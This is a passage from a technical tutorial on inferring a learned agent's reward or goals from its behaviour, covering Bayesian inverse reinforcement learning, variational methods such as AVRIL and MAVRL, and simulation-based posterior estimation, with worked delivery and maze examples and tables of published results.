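Bayesian IRL and maximum-entropy IRL both make better behaviour exponentially more likely, but they can assign different probabilities to the same behaviour under the same goal. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally rewarding paths to a destination. At the first junction, one road leads straight there, while the other splits into two further on. The maximum-entropy model gives each path a probability of one third. The Boltzmann-rational model used in Bayesian IRL compares actions at each junction, so it gives the direct path one half and the others one quarter each.

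Suppose an agent takes the direct path half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, it has no preference. Under the maximum-entropy model, the direct path must be worth log 2 (about 0.69) units more than either alternative. The preference inferred from the same behaviour therefore depends on which model of choice the observer assumes.

Ziebart and colleagues compared the models using GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a road network with more than 300,000 segments. On 7,403 trips withheld from training, the maximum-entropy model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 77.3% for the action-based model. The withheld routes had an average log probability of −6.85 under the maximum-entropy model and −7.91 under the action-based model, which makes a typical route nearly three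 times as probable under the maximum-entropy model. These results are for taxi drivers, and a neural network trained by reinforcement learning may make different mistakes. The test also measured only prediction, so it doesn't show whether the inferred road preferences were the drivers' real ones.

### Why each candidate reward requires planning

In the delivery example, the value of an action is simply its immediate reward. In a maze, the value of turning left depends on where the mouse can go next, what it would do there, and so on to the end of the run. The Bellman equation expresses this dependence:

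Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q\*(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The unknown values appear on both sides, so the observer usually has to solve the equation for all states together. If a candidate reward moves the cheese to another square, the value of almost every action in the maze changes. Each new candidate therefore poses a complete planning problem, and an MCMC sampler may consider thousands of candidates.

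Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, reduces this work. It changes the reward in small steps and keeps track of the current optimal policy. While that policy stays optimal, the action values are a linear function of the rewards and take comparatively little computation to update. If a change makes another policy better, PolicyWalk starts from the old policy and improves it, which usually takes only a few rounds. But the computation required still rises steeply as the environment grows.

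#### ValueWalk: from action values to rewards

The calculation is much easier in the other direction. If the observer already has the optimal action values, rearranging the Bellman equation gives the reward directly:

R(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q\*(s′, a′).

For example, if γ is 0.9 and an action with a value of 9 leads to a state whose best action has a value of 10, the observer can calculate the action's immediate reward as 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0.

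*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in its ValueWalk algorithm. The algorithm proposes a set of action values and derives the rewards from them. It then computes the likelihood from the action values and the prior from the rewards, with a correction factor for the change from rewards to action values. ValueWalk also calculates how the posterior changes as the action values change. It uses this gradient in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that proposes distant but still plausible candidates.

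On a nine-state grid, ValueWalk and PolicyWalk produced statistically indistinguishable posteriors, but at very different speeds. The table gives the seconds each method needed per effective sample, a measure that corrects for correlation between successive draws.

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
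| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the largest grid, PolicyWalk would take almost three days to produce 1,000 effective samples, while ValueWalk would take about 13 minutes. Switching to a better sampling method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, makes PolicyWalk 13 times faster, and working with action values makes it another 24 times faster.

ValueWalk also works in environments with continuous states, where it samples the parameters of a function that estimates action values. On three standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, it took 2 to 19 hours.

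### Variational methods and MAVRL

Variational inference is usually faster than MCMC because it replaces sampling with optimization. The observer chooses a simple family of distributions, such as Gaussians, and adjusts a member q(R) of that family to resemble the posterior. The usual objective is

E_q[ log p(D | R) ] − KL(q(R) ‖ p(R)).

The first term favours distributions whose reward functions make the recorded behaviour likely. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes distributions that are far from the prior.

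*Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) applied this approach in a framework called AVRIL. One neural network, the encoder, takes in a state and action and outputs a mean and variance for the reward. Another network estimates the action values, and a penalty keeps the rewards and action values consistent with the Bellman equation. AVRIL trains both networks together, so it never has to solve a planning problem for a candidate reward. On the control tasks that took ValueWalk hours, AVRIL finished in one to five minutes.

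*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) extends AVRIL to infer one reward function from demonstrations, pairwise preferences, ratings and stop signals, which a supervisor gives when an agent's performance becomes unacceptable. Each kind of evidence has its own likelihood. Demonstrations follow the Boltzmann-rational formula. The probability of preferring one trajectory to another depends on the difference between their returns, and the probability of a stop rises as the agent's losses accumulate. Because all the evidence enters as likelihoods, the observer doesn't have to set the weight of each kind by hand.

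On three small grids, MAVRL took 4.5 to 4.9 seconds and MCMC took about 155 seconds. Baur and colleagues report that MAVRL's performance was comparable or better. They score performance by training a new policy on the inferred reward and measuring its return under the true reward, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is a nearly optimal policy. On a grid with a cliff, MAVRL scored 100 with all four kinds of evidence and 84.1 with the best single kind. The inferred reward was also closer to the true one by a measure that ignores constant shifts, positive rescaling and potential-based shaping.

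Part of that gain came from having more data. When Baur and colleagues held the total number of observations at 64, the combination scored 46.3 on another grid, compared with 74.5 for preferences alone. An observer who can collect only a limited number of observations may therefore do better to concentrate on the most informative kind. The feedback in all these tests was also simulated.

#### Amortized inference with an explicit likelihood

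MAVRL is amortized because its encoder learns a general rule for turning states and actions into reward estimates. After training, it can estimate the reward for another state and action in one pass, without a separate optimization. But Baur and colleagues train the encoder on a single collection of evidence about one reward function, so the observer has to retrain it to study an agent with a different goal.

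MAVRL also depends on explicit formulas for the probability of each demonstration, preference, rating and stop, so it is amortized but not simulation-based. A simulation-based network needs no such formulas. If it learns from many agents with different goals, it can amortize inference across agents, so each new agent needs only a quick pass through the network.

#### How reliable the uncertainty is

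AVRIL gives up some accuracy in its uncertainty estimates to run faster. In the nine-state grid, Bajgar and colleagues found that AVRIL's posterior was much narrower for some states than the one from MCMC, and that it gave extremely low probability to the true rewards of both the goal and a dangerous square. They attribute this to the network for action values, which produces a single estimate and ties the rewards to it. MAVRL also learns a single estimate of the action values, so its posterior may be too narrow for the same reason.

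*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (QVIRL; Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem by learning a distribution over the action values and deriving the distribution over rewards from it. QVIRL also models how the action values vary together. This matters because choices depend only on the differences between action values, so the record can determine those differences while leaving the common level uncertain. The maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian, so QVIRL has to approximate it. Bajgar and colleagues applied QVIRL to two Atari games and describe it as the first Bayesian IRL method to train from raw pixels.

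### What the observer has to supply

To calculate any of these likelihoods, the observer needs a record of the states the agent visited and the actions it took there. A summary such as the average score is not enough for these formulas, because it leaves out the choices whose probabilities the observer must calculate.

The observer also needs to be able to compute or learn action values in the environment. PolicyWalk requires the transition probabilities. AVRIL and MAVRL can work from recorded transitions alone, but then they may miss what the agent avoided. In the nine-state grid, the demonstrator never entered the dangerous square, and AVRIL's reward estimate for that square was no lower than for most other squares. A version of AVRIL with access to the transition probabilities corrected this, because it could account for where the untaken actions would have led.

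Finally, the observer needs a behaviour model that is simple enough to write down and close enough to the agent's real behaviour. A wrong value of β alone can reverse a conclusion. If the observer of the ten deliveries assumes that β is 4 instead of 2, an agent with w = 0.8 should take the short route 92% of the time, so three long routes in ten would be unlikely for that agent. The posterior probability of w = 0.8 then falls from 66% to 24%, and that of w = 0.5 rises from 33% to 76%.

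Baur and colleagues tested a much larger error by generating demonstrations from an almost random agent (β = 0.1) while MAVRL assumed a highly reliable one (β = 10). With demonstrations alone, the score fell from 80.4 to 15.0 on the cliff grid and from 95.0 to 9.9 on a grid with sparse rewards, but barely changed on a third grid. Adding accurate preferences, ratings and stops raised the scores on the first two grids only to 38.1 and 50.0. When they instead corrupted any one of the other three kinds of evidence, the combination kept at least 90% of its performance on those grids. In these tests, a wrong behaviour model did the most damage when it applied to demonstrations, which are often the only evidence an observer of a learned agent has.

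## Simulation-based inference, first step: building a population of agents with known goals

Simulation-based inference replaces the formula for an agent's choices with a program that generates behaviour. Running this program for many goals drawn from the prior produces pairs of known goal parameters θ and recorded behaviour x.

The delivery example shows how an observer can get a posterior from such pairs. Suppose the observer simulates 1,000 agents with a weight on time of 0.2, 1,000 with 0.5 and 1,000 with 0.8, and each agent makes ten deliveries in situation A. On average, about 2 agents in the lowest group take the short route exactly seven times, compared with 117 in the middle group and 236 in the highest. Among these 355 agents, about two thirds have a weight of 0.8 and one third have a weight of 0.5. Bayes' rule gave the same answer earlier, but here the observer only had to count.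 Counting fails for long records because almost no simulated record will match the real one exactly, so a neural network has to generalize from the pairs.

### What the simulator must contain

The simulator needs an environment, a set of goal parameters, a way of turning goals into actions, and a procedure for recording behaviour. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025) explain in their practical guide, *Simulation-Based Inference*, that the method works with any simulator that can run forwards, and that the observer doesn't need a likelihood, gradients or access to the program's inner workings. The rule that turns goals into actions can therefore be an entire reinforcement learning run, even though nobody could write down the probability that the run produces a particular behaviour.

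The environment should present the same kinds of situations that appear in the real agent's record, and the simulated logs should omit whatever that record omits. If the real record leaves out the agent's failed attempts, for example, the simulated logs must too. Otherwise the network could learn to rely on information that the real record lacks.

### Choosing the prior over goals

The prior also determines which agents the training data contain. If it is too narrow, the real agent may behave unlike any simulated one, and Deistler and colleagues warn that the network's answer can then be erratic instead of merely uncertain. If it is too broad, the observer simulates many agents that are nothing like the real one.

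A uniform prior is common but not neutral. If the delivery agent's weight on time is uniform between 0 and 1, there is a 9% chance that time counts for more than ten times as much as safety. If the logarithm of the ratio between the two weights is uniform instead, with the ratio between 1/100 and 100, the chance is 25%.

Evenly spaced weights also don't give an even spread of behaviour. *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Mannion and Mason, 2024) uses the game Deep Sea Treasure, in which an agent weighs the value of ten treasures against the time needed to reach them. Each treasure is the best choice for a range of weights. Some ranges are wide and others very narrow, so an even grid of weights produces many agents that seek some treasures and few that seek others.

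The observer also has to consider the parameters together. Huang and Radev (2025), in *Modeling Multi-Agent Motion Dynamics in Immersive Rooms*, simulate groups of people moving around a virtual-reality room. They note that several parameters often have to be adjusted jointly to keep such simulations sensible, which makes the results highly sensitive to the prior. Reward weights raise the same problem. For example, a driving agent with a large penalty for collisions and a small reward for arriving may stay parked. *Complex Instruction Following with Diverse Style Policies in Football Games* (2025), which varies an agent's preferences over ten behaviours, likewise warns that many combinations might produce ambiguous or ineffective play.

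Moon, Oulasvirta and Lee (2023), in *Amortized Inference with User Simulations*, measured how much the prior matters. They use simulations, including one of people typing on a touchscreen, to infer computer users' characteristics. They trained one inference network on agents from a uniform prior and another on agents from a prior weighted towards values in earlier research, then tested each network on simulated agents from both priors. The table shows R², which is 1 when the network recovers a parameter perfectly.

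| Parameter | Uniform training, uniform test | Literature training, uniform test | Uniform training, literature test | Literature training, literature test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of noticing an error | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Preference for speed over accuracy | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Motor resources of the finger | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

Both networks did worse on agents from the other prior, so a uniform prior is not a safe default. On real typists, the literature-based prior led to better predictions on 8 of 12 measures.

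An observer of a new learned agent has no such literature, but usually knows the reward that the developers used. One reasonable prior puts most of its probability near that reward and some on each suspected proxy. Before running the full set of simulations, the observer can do a prior predictive check, which simulates some agents from the prior to see whether their behaviour covers the real agent's recorded behaviour. Deistler and colleagues note that the observer can often reuse these simulations in the training set.

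### Planning, separate training or a shared policy

In a small environment, the observer can produce each agent by planning. The observer solves the Bellman equation for a given θ to get the action values, then uses a choice rule to turn them into behaviour. Each agent then pursues exactly the goal it is labelled with, and makes only the mistakes that the observer adds. But planning becomes impractical in large environments, and planned agents lack the habits that a learned agent picks up in training.

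Training a separate agent for each θ comes closest to the real agent's history, but it is slow. Moon, Do and colleagues (2022), in *Speeding up Inference with User Simulators through Policy Modulation*, report that optimizing one policy for a simulated computer user takes from several hours to a few days on a normal computer. Even at one hour each, training 262,000 agents would take 30 years on one machine. Separate training is practical only for simple tasks or small populations. In Deep Sea Treasure, Lu and colleagues learned a separate table of action values for each set of weights, spaced 0.01 apart. The tables converged faster than a shared network, which sometimes failed to converge.

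Separately trained agents can also fail to learn. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) trained agents on different versions of a reward, and agents performed very poorly with three of the randomly chosen versions. A failed agent's behaviour reveals little about its reward. But if the observer discards the failures, the remaining agents' rewards no longer follow the intended prior.

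The remaining option is to train a single policy that takes θ as an input. After one long training run, the observer can produce an agent with any goal in the family by changing θ.

### A policy that takes its goal as an input

Training aims to make the policy perform well on average over the prior. For a task with a single action, *Amortized Thompson Sampling and Efficient Information-Directed Sampling for Simulator-Based Design* (2026), which trains such a policy to choose experiments, writes the objective as

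J(ψ) = E[ R(a, θ) ], with θ drawn from p(θ) and a drawn from π(a | θ; ψ).

ψ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy network. In a longer task, the return replaces the single reward. Because J is an average over the prior, a policy can score well while performing badly for rare goals. An observer should therefore check the policy's performance across the whole range of θ before using it to generate data.

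Moon, Oulasvirta and Lee built such a policy for a simulated user who searches a menu for an item. Its θ contains four numbers: how long the eye rests on an item, how long a selection takes, the probability of recalling the whole menu, and the probability of noticing a neighbouring item through peripheral vision. These are abilities rather than goals, but they affect which search strategy is best. The same technique works for goals. In their 2022 study, Moon and colleagues also conditioned a policy on the weights that a user gives to clicking successfully, saving effort and saving time.

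The menu-search policy is a Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of every available action. According to the *Supplementary Material for “Amortized Inference with User Simulations”*, its inputs are 18 numbers that describe the state of the task and the four numbers in θ. Two layers of 64 units process these inputs, and a final layer outputs nine action values. The second and final layers also receive θ directly. The network has only about 6,500 adjustable numbers. According to the 2022 study, feeding θ into the later layers should let the policy vary more than feeding it in only at the start, and should make training more stable than using a second network to generate all the policy's weights.

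Lu and colleagues use a similar network for goals, which they call a dynamic-weight agent. They train it as follows:

1. At the start of each episode, draw a set of utility weights w.
2. Let the agent act, usually choosing the action with the highest Q(s, a, w) but sometimes exploring.
3. After each step, multiply the reward for each objective by its weight, add the results to get a single reward r, and store the step together with w.
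4. Draw stored steps at random, and adjust the network so that Q(s, a, w) moves towards r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′, w).

In one of their environments, the agent crosses roads to collect items. Its weights cover time, items, traffic violations, collisions and hitting walls. It takes a long detour to avoid the road when the weight is 1 on time and 50 on collisions, but takes the short way across when both are 10. After training, the observer can produce either agent by changing the weights in the input, without further learning.

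*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) applies the idea to a more complicated task, driving. It trains a policy that takes ten numbers as input, including a target speed and penalties for collisions and discomfort. Each simulated driver draws new values at the start of every training episode, and fixing the values later gives the driver a particular style.

Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, reuse experience to train an agent on several rewards without extra interaction with the environment. The agent collects experience under one main reward, and the training procedure calculates what each stored step would have earned under altered versions of that reward. For example, a short delivery that saves one unit of time earns 0.2 for an agent with w = 0.2 and 0.8 for an agent with w = 0.8, so one delivery can help train both. But because all the experience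 comes from pursuing the main reward, it may contain few of the situations that an agent with a very different goal would seek out.

Agents with different weights may still behave the same way. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), vehicles with a very low penalty for leaving the road left it more often, but raising the coefficient above 0.25 made no further difference. An observer who counted only how often a vehicle left the road could therefore not distinguish a coefficient of 0.3 from one of 0.9. Plotting behaviour against each parameter before training an inference network shows where the behaviour stops changing.

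*UBCL* (2025), a method for creating varied game players, conditions its policy on target amounts of behaviour, because raising a reward weight produces more of a behaviour but cannot set an exact amount. Reward weights are still the better label for goal inference, because a target amount describes what the agent does without specifying what it is pursuing.

### What a shared policy leaves out

A shared network uses the same parameters for every goal, so agents with similar goals tend to behave similarly and make similar mistakes. Separately trained agents can behave differently even when they have the same reward. A different random seed, network architecture or order of training episodes may lead one agent to follow the left-hand wall of a maze and another to cross the middle. A population from one shared network contains little of this variation, so an inference network trained on it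 may treat an accidental habit as evidence about the goal and produce a posterior that is too narrow.

The observer can check for this by training a few dozen separate agents, each at a chosen value of θ, and comparing their behaviour with that of the shared policy. Moon and colleagues evaluated their 2022 policy by comparing it with individually trained policies. If the differences are large, the observer can train several shared policies with different seeds, architectures and training histories, and draw agents from all of them.

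Training on a known reward also does not ensure that an agent has a known goal. Some mice trained to find cheese may seek the corner instead, yet all of them would carry the label "cheese" in the training data. The inference network would then learn to label corner-seeking behaviour "cheese", which is the mistake it is meant to detect. To get reliable labels, the observer should train the simulated agents in varied situations where the candidate goals lead to different behaviour, and test them in such situations before including them. To include corner-seekers, the observer should reward some agents for reaching the corner itself.

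### Adding mistakes on purpose

A fully trained policy usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but the real agent may not be so consistent. Lu and colleagues therefore add mistakes with a method called truncated soft Q sampling. In each state, they rank the actions by value, keep the best N and choose among those as a Boltzmann-rational agent would. (The published formula has a minus sign before β, which would favour the worst actions and contradicts the paper's description.) Suppose four actions have values of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and β is 1. An ordinary Boltzmann-rational agent picks them 64%, 24%, 9% and 3% of the time. If N is 2, the agent picks the best action 73% of the time and the second best 27%, so it makes plausible mistakes but never picks either of the two worst actions.

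Half of Lu and colleagues' training demonstrations are optimal and half contain these mistakes. Their tests use the same mix, so the method's high accuracy there does not show that it can handle unfamiliar kinds of mistakes. An observer who doesn't know how error-prone the real agent is can draw new values of β and N for each simulated agent. The inference network then has to allow for agents of varying reliability, much as a Bayesian observer does by putting a prior on β.

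A learned agent may also make systematic mistakes, such as taking the wrong turning at the same junction every time. The observer can simulate such errors by stopping training early, limiting how far ahead the agent plans or giving it incomplete information. Moon, Oulasvirta and Lee model people clicking on moving targets this way. Their model's parameters include a limit on how far ahead the user plans, as well as noise in vision and movement, and the policy learns to act as well as it can within those limits.

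### Choosing the record of behaviour

A full trajectory keeps every state and action in order, but it gives the inference network a large and complicated input. A summary statistic reduces the trajectory to a few numbers. If the delivery agent makes each choice independently, the number of short routes is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it keeps all the information about w in the record. If the agent follows a fixed timetable, the count does not show the timetable.

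In the menu-search study, each record contains four numbers: the mean and standard deviation of search times with the target present and with it absent. These summaries omit the eye movements and the order of the trials, but they were enough to recover three of the four parameters well.

Lu and colleagues compare two summaries, the total reward for each objective and the number of times the agent visits each location. Reward totals led to more accurate inference in Deep Sea Treasure, visit counts did better in the road-crossing game, and the two did about equally well in a third environment. Lu and colleagues suggest that the locations an agent visits are a more reliable sign of its preferences where chance strongly affects the rewards. Visit counts discard the order of events. Reward totals can hide a proxy goal because they cover only the listed objectives. For example, a cheese-seeker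 and a corner-seeker would have the same totals in mazes where the cheese is in the corner.

The observer can also train an embedding network to summarise the trajectory. Training it together with the inference network teaches it to keep whatever helps to recover θ. For the clicking task, Moon, Oulasvirta and Lee give the embedding network the cursor's position every 50 milliseconds and the outcome of each trial. It reduces each trial to 32 numbers and combines the trials in a way that ignores their order. This suits a fixed policy, but it would hide changes in an agent that learns or remembers from one trial to the next.

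Learned summaries generally require more simulations. They may also keep details that the simulator gets wrong, since those details can still help identify θ among simulated agents. Deistler and colleagues note that researchers often choose summaries by hand for this reason, keeping only features they expect the simulator to reproduce well.

### How many simulations are needed

Moon, Oulasvirta and Lee report their training set sizes for three tasks. The times below are for 16 processor cores and exclude policy training.

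| Task | Parameter settings | Trials per setting | Total trials | Simulation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu search | 262,000 | 256 | 67 million | 1.5 hours |
| Pointing and clicking | 262,000 | 32 | 8 million | 7 hours |
| Touchscreen typing | 66,000 | 16 | 1 million | 14 hours |

A typing trial took roughly 600 times as long to simulate as a menu search, so the number of trials alone is a poor measure of computing time. An earlier method that re-optimized the policy for each candidate θ took 37 hours to fit the menu-search model to a single dataset. The 67 million trials took far less time, and the observer can reuse them for every new user.

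The observer must also divide the budget between more parameter settings, which cover the prior more densely, and more trials per setting, which make each simulated record less noisy. Ideally, each simulated record is about as long as the real one, so that the network learns how uncertain its estimates should be given that amount of behaviour. The typing study comes close, with 16 trials per simulated user and an average of 13.5 per real user.

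If a learned agent's policy is a large network, even one episode may be slow to simulate. A practical compromise is to generate most of the data with shared policies and keep a smaller set of separately trained agents for testing. Deistler and colleagues point out that simulation is often the step that takes the most computation, so it is also worth storing the full trajectories, which the observer can reuse to compare different summaries and inference networks.

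## Simulation-based inference, second step: training and checking the posterior network

The simplest way to use the population of simulated agents is rejection sampling, in which the observer keeps every agent whose recorded behaviour matches the real agent's and discards the rest. The goals of the remaining agents are a sample from the posterior.

The earlier count of delivery agents that took exactly seven short routes was an example. It agreed with Bayes' rule because the prior determines how many agents start with each weight and the likelihood determines what fraction of them remain.

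The number of matching agents falls quickly as the matching gets stricter. In that example, 355 of the 3,000 agents matched, but only about 3 would remain if the order of the routes also had to match. With thirty deliveries in the same proportions, even an agent with a weight of 0.8 would reproduce the exact sequence only about once in 130 million attempts.

Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) therefore keeps every simulated agent whose record is within a tolerance ε of the real one, using a measure of distance that the observer chooses. If six, seven or eight short routes all count as a match, about 13 agents with a weight of 0.2 remain, 366 with 0.5 and 653 with 0.8. The sample is now three times as large, but the share of the lowest weight has risen from 0.005 to 0.013. *Fast ε-free Inference of Simulation Models with Bayesian Conditional Density Estimation* (Papamakarios and Murray,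 2016) explains that the ABC posterior is typically broader than the true one. It becomes exact only as ε approaches zero, when hardly any simulation matches. ABC also needs a sensible distance between records, which is easy to define for counts of routes but much harder for two paths through a maze.

### Training a network to output the posterior

Neural posterior estimation (NPE) uses all the simulated agents, including those that behaved unlike the real one. A network takes in a record x and outputs a probability distribution q(θ | x) over goals. Training adjusts the network to minimize the loss

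L = −E[ log q(θ | x) ],

where the average runs over the simulated pairs of goals and records. The loss is low when the network gives high probability to the goal that each agent really had.

The agents that took seven short routes illustrate why this produces the posterior. The network receives the same input for each of them, so it must give the same output. About 0.5% of these agents have a weight of 0.2, 33% have 0.5 and 66.4% have 0.8. The table shows the average loss on this group for three possible outputs.

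| Answer | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.10 |
| Overconfident | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.950 | 1.12 |
| True posterior | 0.005 | 0.330 | 0.664 | 0.67 |

The overconfident answer favours the right weight for most of these agents, yet it scores worse than a uniform guess because it is so wrong about the third of them with a weight of 0.5. In general, the average loss for a record x is

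−Σ p(θ | x) log q(θ | x) = H(p(θ | x)) + KL(p(θ | x) ‖ q(θ | x)).

H is the entropy of the true posterior, which the network cannot change. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative and is zero only if q equals the true posterior. The network therefore minimises its loss by outputting the true posterior for every record, although nobody calculates a likelihood or a posterior during training.

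Papamakarios and Murray prove this result for an unlimited number of simulated pairs and a network flexible enough to represent the posterior. With a limited number of pairs, the network can memorize the training agents' goals and become overconfident about new agents. The usual precaution is to set some agents aside and stop training when the loss on them stops falling. The observer should set aside all of an agent's episodes together, because the network could otherwise match a held-out episode to an agent it was trained on.

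The proof also covers goals drawn from a distribution p̃(θ) other than the prior. The network then learns the posterior multiplied by p̃(θ)/p(θ), a factor the observer can divide out. For example, if the population contains twice as many agents at the lowest weight as at each of the others, the observer halves the network's probability for that weight and rescales the three probabilities to sum to one.

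Agents that fail to learn need no such correction. Deistler and colleagues note that an observer using NPE can discard failed simulations. Suppose that half of the agents trained on a particular reward fail, and that the real agent is clearly competent. Discarding the failures halves the number of training examples for that reward. This is the right proportion, because only half of the agents trained on that reward are competent. The argument works only if the record itself shows whether an agent has failed.

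### Posteriors with several peaks

The simplest NPE network outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian, but some records fit quite different goals. Suppose the delivery log shows that the agent took the same route on eight days out of ten, but not which route. This record is about 3.3 times as probable under a weight of 0.2 or 0.8 as under 0.5. A single Gaussian would have to centre on 0.5, between the two weights that explain the record well.

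One solution is a mixture of Gaussians, which Papamakarios and Murray use. Their network outputs the mean, spread and weight of each component, but the researcher has to choose the number of components in advance.

A normalising flow is more flexible. It starts with a random number z from a standard Gaussian and turns it into a goal parameter with an invertible function, θ = g(z; x). The network sets the shape of this function according to the record x. Because each θ comes from exactly one z, the density is easy to calculate:

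q(θ | x) = n(z) × |dz/dθ|, with z = g⁻¹(θ; x).

Here n is the standard Gaussian density, and the derivative measures how much the function squeezes or stretches the values of z around that point. Squeezing raises the density and stretching lowers it. To produce two peaks, the function stretches a narrow band of z around zero across the gap between them and squeezes the values on either side into two clusters. With several goal parameters, the determinant of a matrix of derivatives replaces the single derivative.

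In their study of computer users, Moon and colleagues built each flow from five simple invertible steps. During training, they ran the flow from θ to z to calculate the loss. To analyse a real user, they drew 1,000 values of z and ran the flow in reverse, which gave 1,000 plausible sets of parameters.

According to Rosso and Mayo (2025), in *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference*, flows must be invertible, which makes it harder for them to represent posteriors with sharp or multiple peaks. Diffusion models instead start from random noise and remove it gradually until a sample from the posterior remains. They can use almost any network architecture and cope better with irregular or missing data, but they take longer to produce each sample. For a handful of goal parameters, a flow is usually flexible enough.

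### Records of different lengths

A flow needs a fixed number of inputs, but one agent may finish a maze in 12 steps and another in 200. The embedding network from the previous section can solve this if its architecture suits the record. A recurrent network processes a trajectory one step at a time, updating a fixed-size list of numbers. A convolutional network detects patterns in short stretches of the trajectory, then in longer ones. Deistler and colleagues use a convolutional network on simulated signals from colliding black holes. It reduces two series of 8,192 measurements to 32 numbers, from which a flow infers the two masses.

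The number of episodes can also vary. Moon and colleagues handle this with attention, which weights each episode's features and averages them. The average has the same number of features for 10 episodes as for 600. But ten identical episodes have the same average as a thousand, even though a thousand should give a much narrower posterior. It is therefore wise to give the network the number of episodes as well.

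The training data must also include records of different lengths. If the real agent's record contains 500 episodes, the observer can simulate 500 for each goal and train the network on subsets of various sizes. A network trained on at most 20 episodes per agent may give a badly wrong posterior when given 500.

### Learning the likelihood or a ratio

NPE's two close relatives train a network to output something other than the posterior.

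In neural likelihood estimation (NLE), the network takes in a goal and outputs a probability distribution over behaviour. The observer combines this likelihood with the prior and samples from the posterior, usually with MCMC. If episodes are independent once the goal is fixed, the likelihood of a record is the product of the likelihoods of its episodes, so a network trained on single episodes can handle any number of them.

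Boelts, Lueckmann and colleagues, in *Flexible and efficient simulation-based inference for models of decision-making*, apply NLE to a model of a person who gathers evidence until it reaches a boundary and then chooses. Each record contains a choice c and a reaction time t, so they split the likelihood into two parts:

p(c, t | θ) = p(c | θ) × p(t | c, θ).

One network learns the probability of each choice, and another learns the distribution of reaction times for a given choice. The same split would suit a delivery agent whose log contains both its route and its travel time. With 100,000 simulated choices, the method was at least as accurate on most measures as an earlier network that had needed 100 billion.

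Multiplying many learned likelihoods also multiplies their errors. If the network overestimates the log-likelihood of each choice by 0.01 under one goal but not under another, the errors add up to 10 over 1,000 choices and inflate the odds of the first goal over the second by a factor of about 22,000. Boelts and colleagues found systematic biases for some parameters with 1,000 choices per person and reduced them by combining the results of five separately trained networks.

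Neural ratio estimation (NRE) trains a classifier instead. Half of its training examples pair a goal with behaviour that the goal produced, and the other half pair a goal with behaviour from a randomly chosen agent. If d is the probability that a perfect classifier gives to a genuine pair, then

d / (1 − d) = p(x | θ) / p(x).

An agent with a weight of 0.8 produces a record of seven short routes 23.6% of the time, compared with 11.8% for the whole population. The ratio is about 1.99, so a perfect classifier would output 0.67. Multiplying the ratio by the prior probability of one third gives the same posterior probability as before, 0.664.

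The table summarizes the practical differences that Deistler and colleagues describe.

| | NPE | NLE | NRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the network learns | Posterior over goals | Likelihood of behaviour | Likelihood divided by its average over the prior |
| Time to analyse a new agent | Milliseconds | Seconds to minutes | Seconds to minutes |
| Long raw trajectories | Well suited | Poorly suited | Well suited |
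| Many independent episodes | Needs simulated sets of episodes | Can train on single episodes | Can train on single episodes |
| Failed simulations | Observer can discard them | Discarding them biases the result | Discarding them biases the result |

### Training for every agent or for one

An amortized network learns the posterior for any record the population might produce. That is wasteful if the observer has only one agent to study, because most of the simulated agents will behave nothing like it. Sequential training concentrates the simulations on goals that could explain the real record. Papamakarios and Murray proceed as follows:

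1. Draw goals from the prior, simulate agents and train a network.
2. Use the network to estimate the posterior for the real record.
3. Draw new goals from that estimate, simulate more agents and continue training.
4. Correct for the changed distribution of goals, and repeat until the estimate settles.

In one test problem, an amortized network used 10,000 simulations and the sequential method used 1,800. Both estimated the posterior for the observed value well, but only the amortized network was also accurate for a wide range of other values.

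Sequential training can reduce the number of simulations, which helps when each simulated agent needs its own reinforcement learning run. However, Deistler and colleagues warn that too few simulations in the first round can lead the method to focus on the wrong goals, and it may never recover. The network also becomes specialized for one record, so the observer would have to repeat all the rounds 200 times to test the procedure on 200 simulated agents.

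### What amortization saved in a study of computer users

In their menu-search study, Moon and colleagues simulated the behaviour and then trained the posterior network for about 10 hours on one workstation. Inferring the four parameters from a new dataset then took about 10 milliseconds, compared with 37 hours for the earlier method, a form of ABC. Analysing all 18 users separately took about a fifth of a second.

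Part of this saving comes from the shared policy, which the earlier method lacked. The pointing-and-clicking task allows a fairer comparison, because an earlier ABC study of it also used a shared policy. ABC needed 30 hours for 20 users, or an hour and a half each. The amortized method needed 7 hours of simulation and 30 hours of network training, then 2.5 seconds for all 20 users. If the hardware was comparable, amortization saves time only beyond about 25 users.

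Amortization is useful even to an observer with a single learned agent, because checking the network properly requires posteriors for hundreds of simulated agents, and an amortized network can compute each one quickly.

#### How well the network recovered the parameters

Moon and colleagues simulated 100 new menu users and compared the network's estimates with the true parameters.

| Menu-search parameter | R² |
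|---|---|
| How long the eye rests on an item | 0.74 |
| How long a selection takes | 0.87 |
| Probability of recalling the menu | 0.82 |
| Probability of noticing a neighbouring item through peripheral vision | 0.33 |

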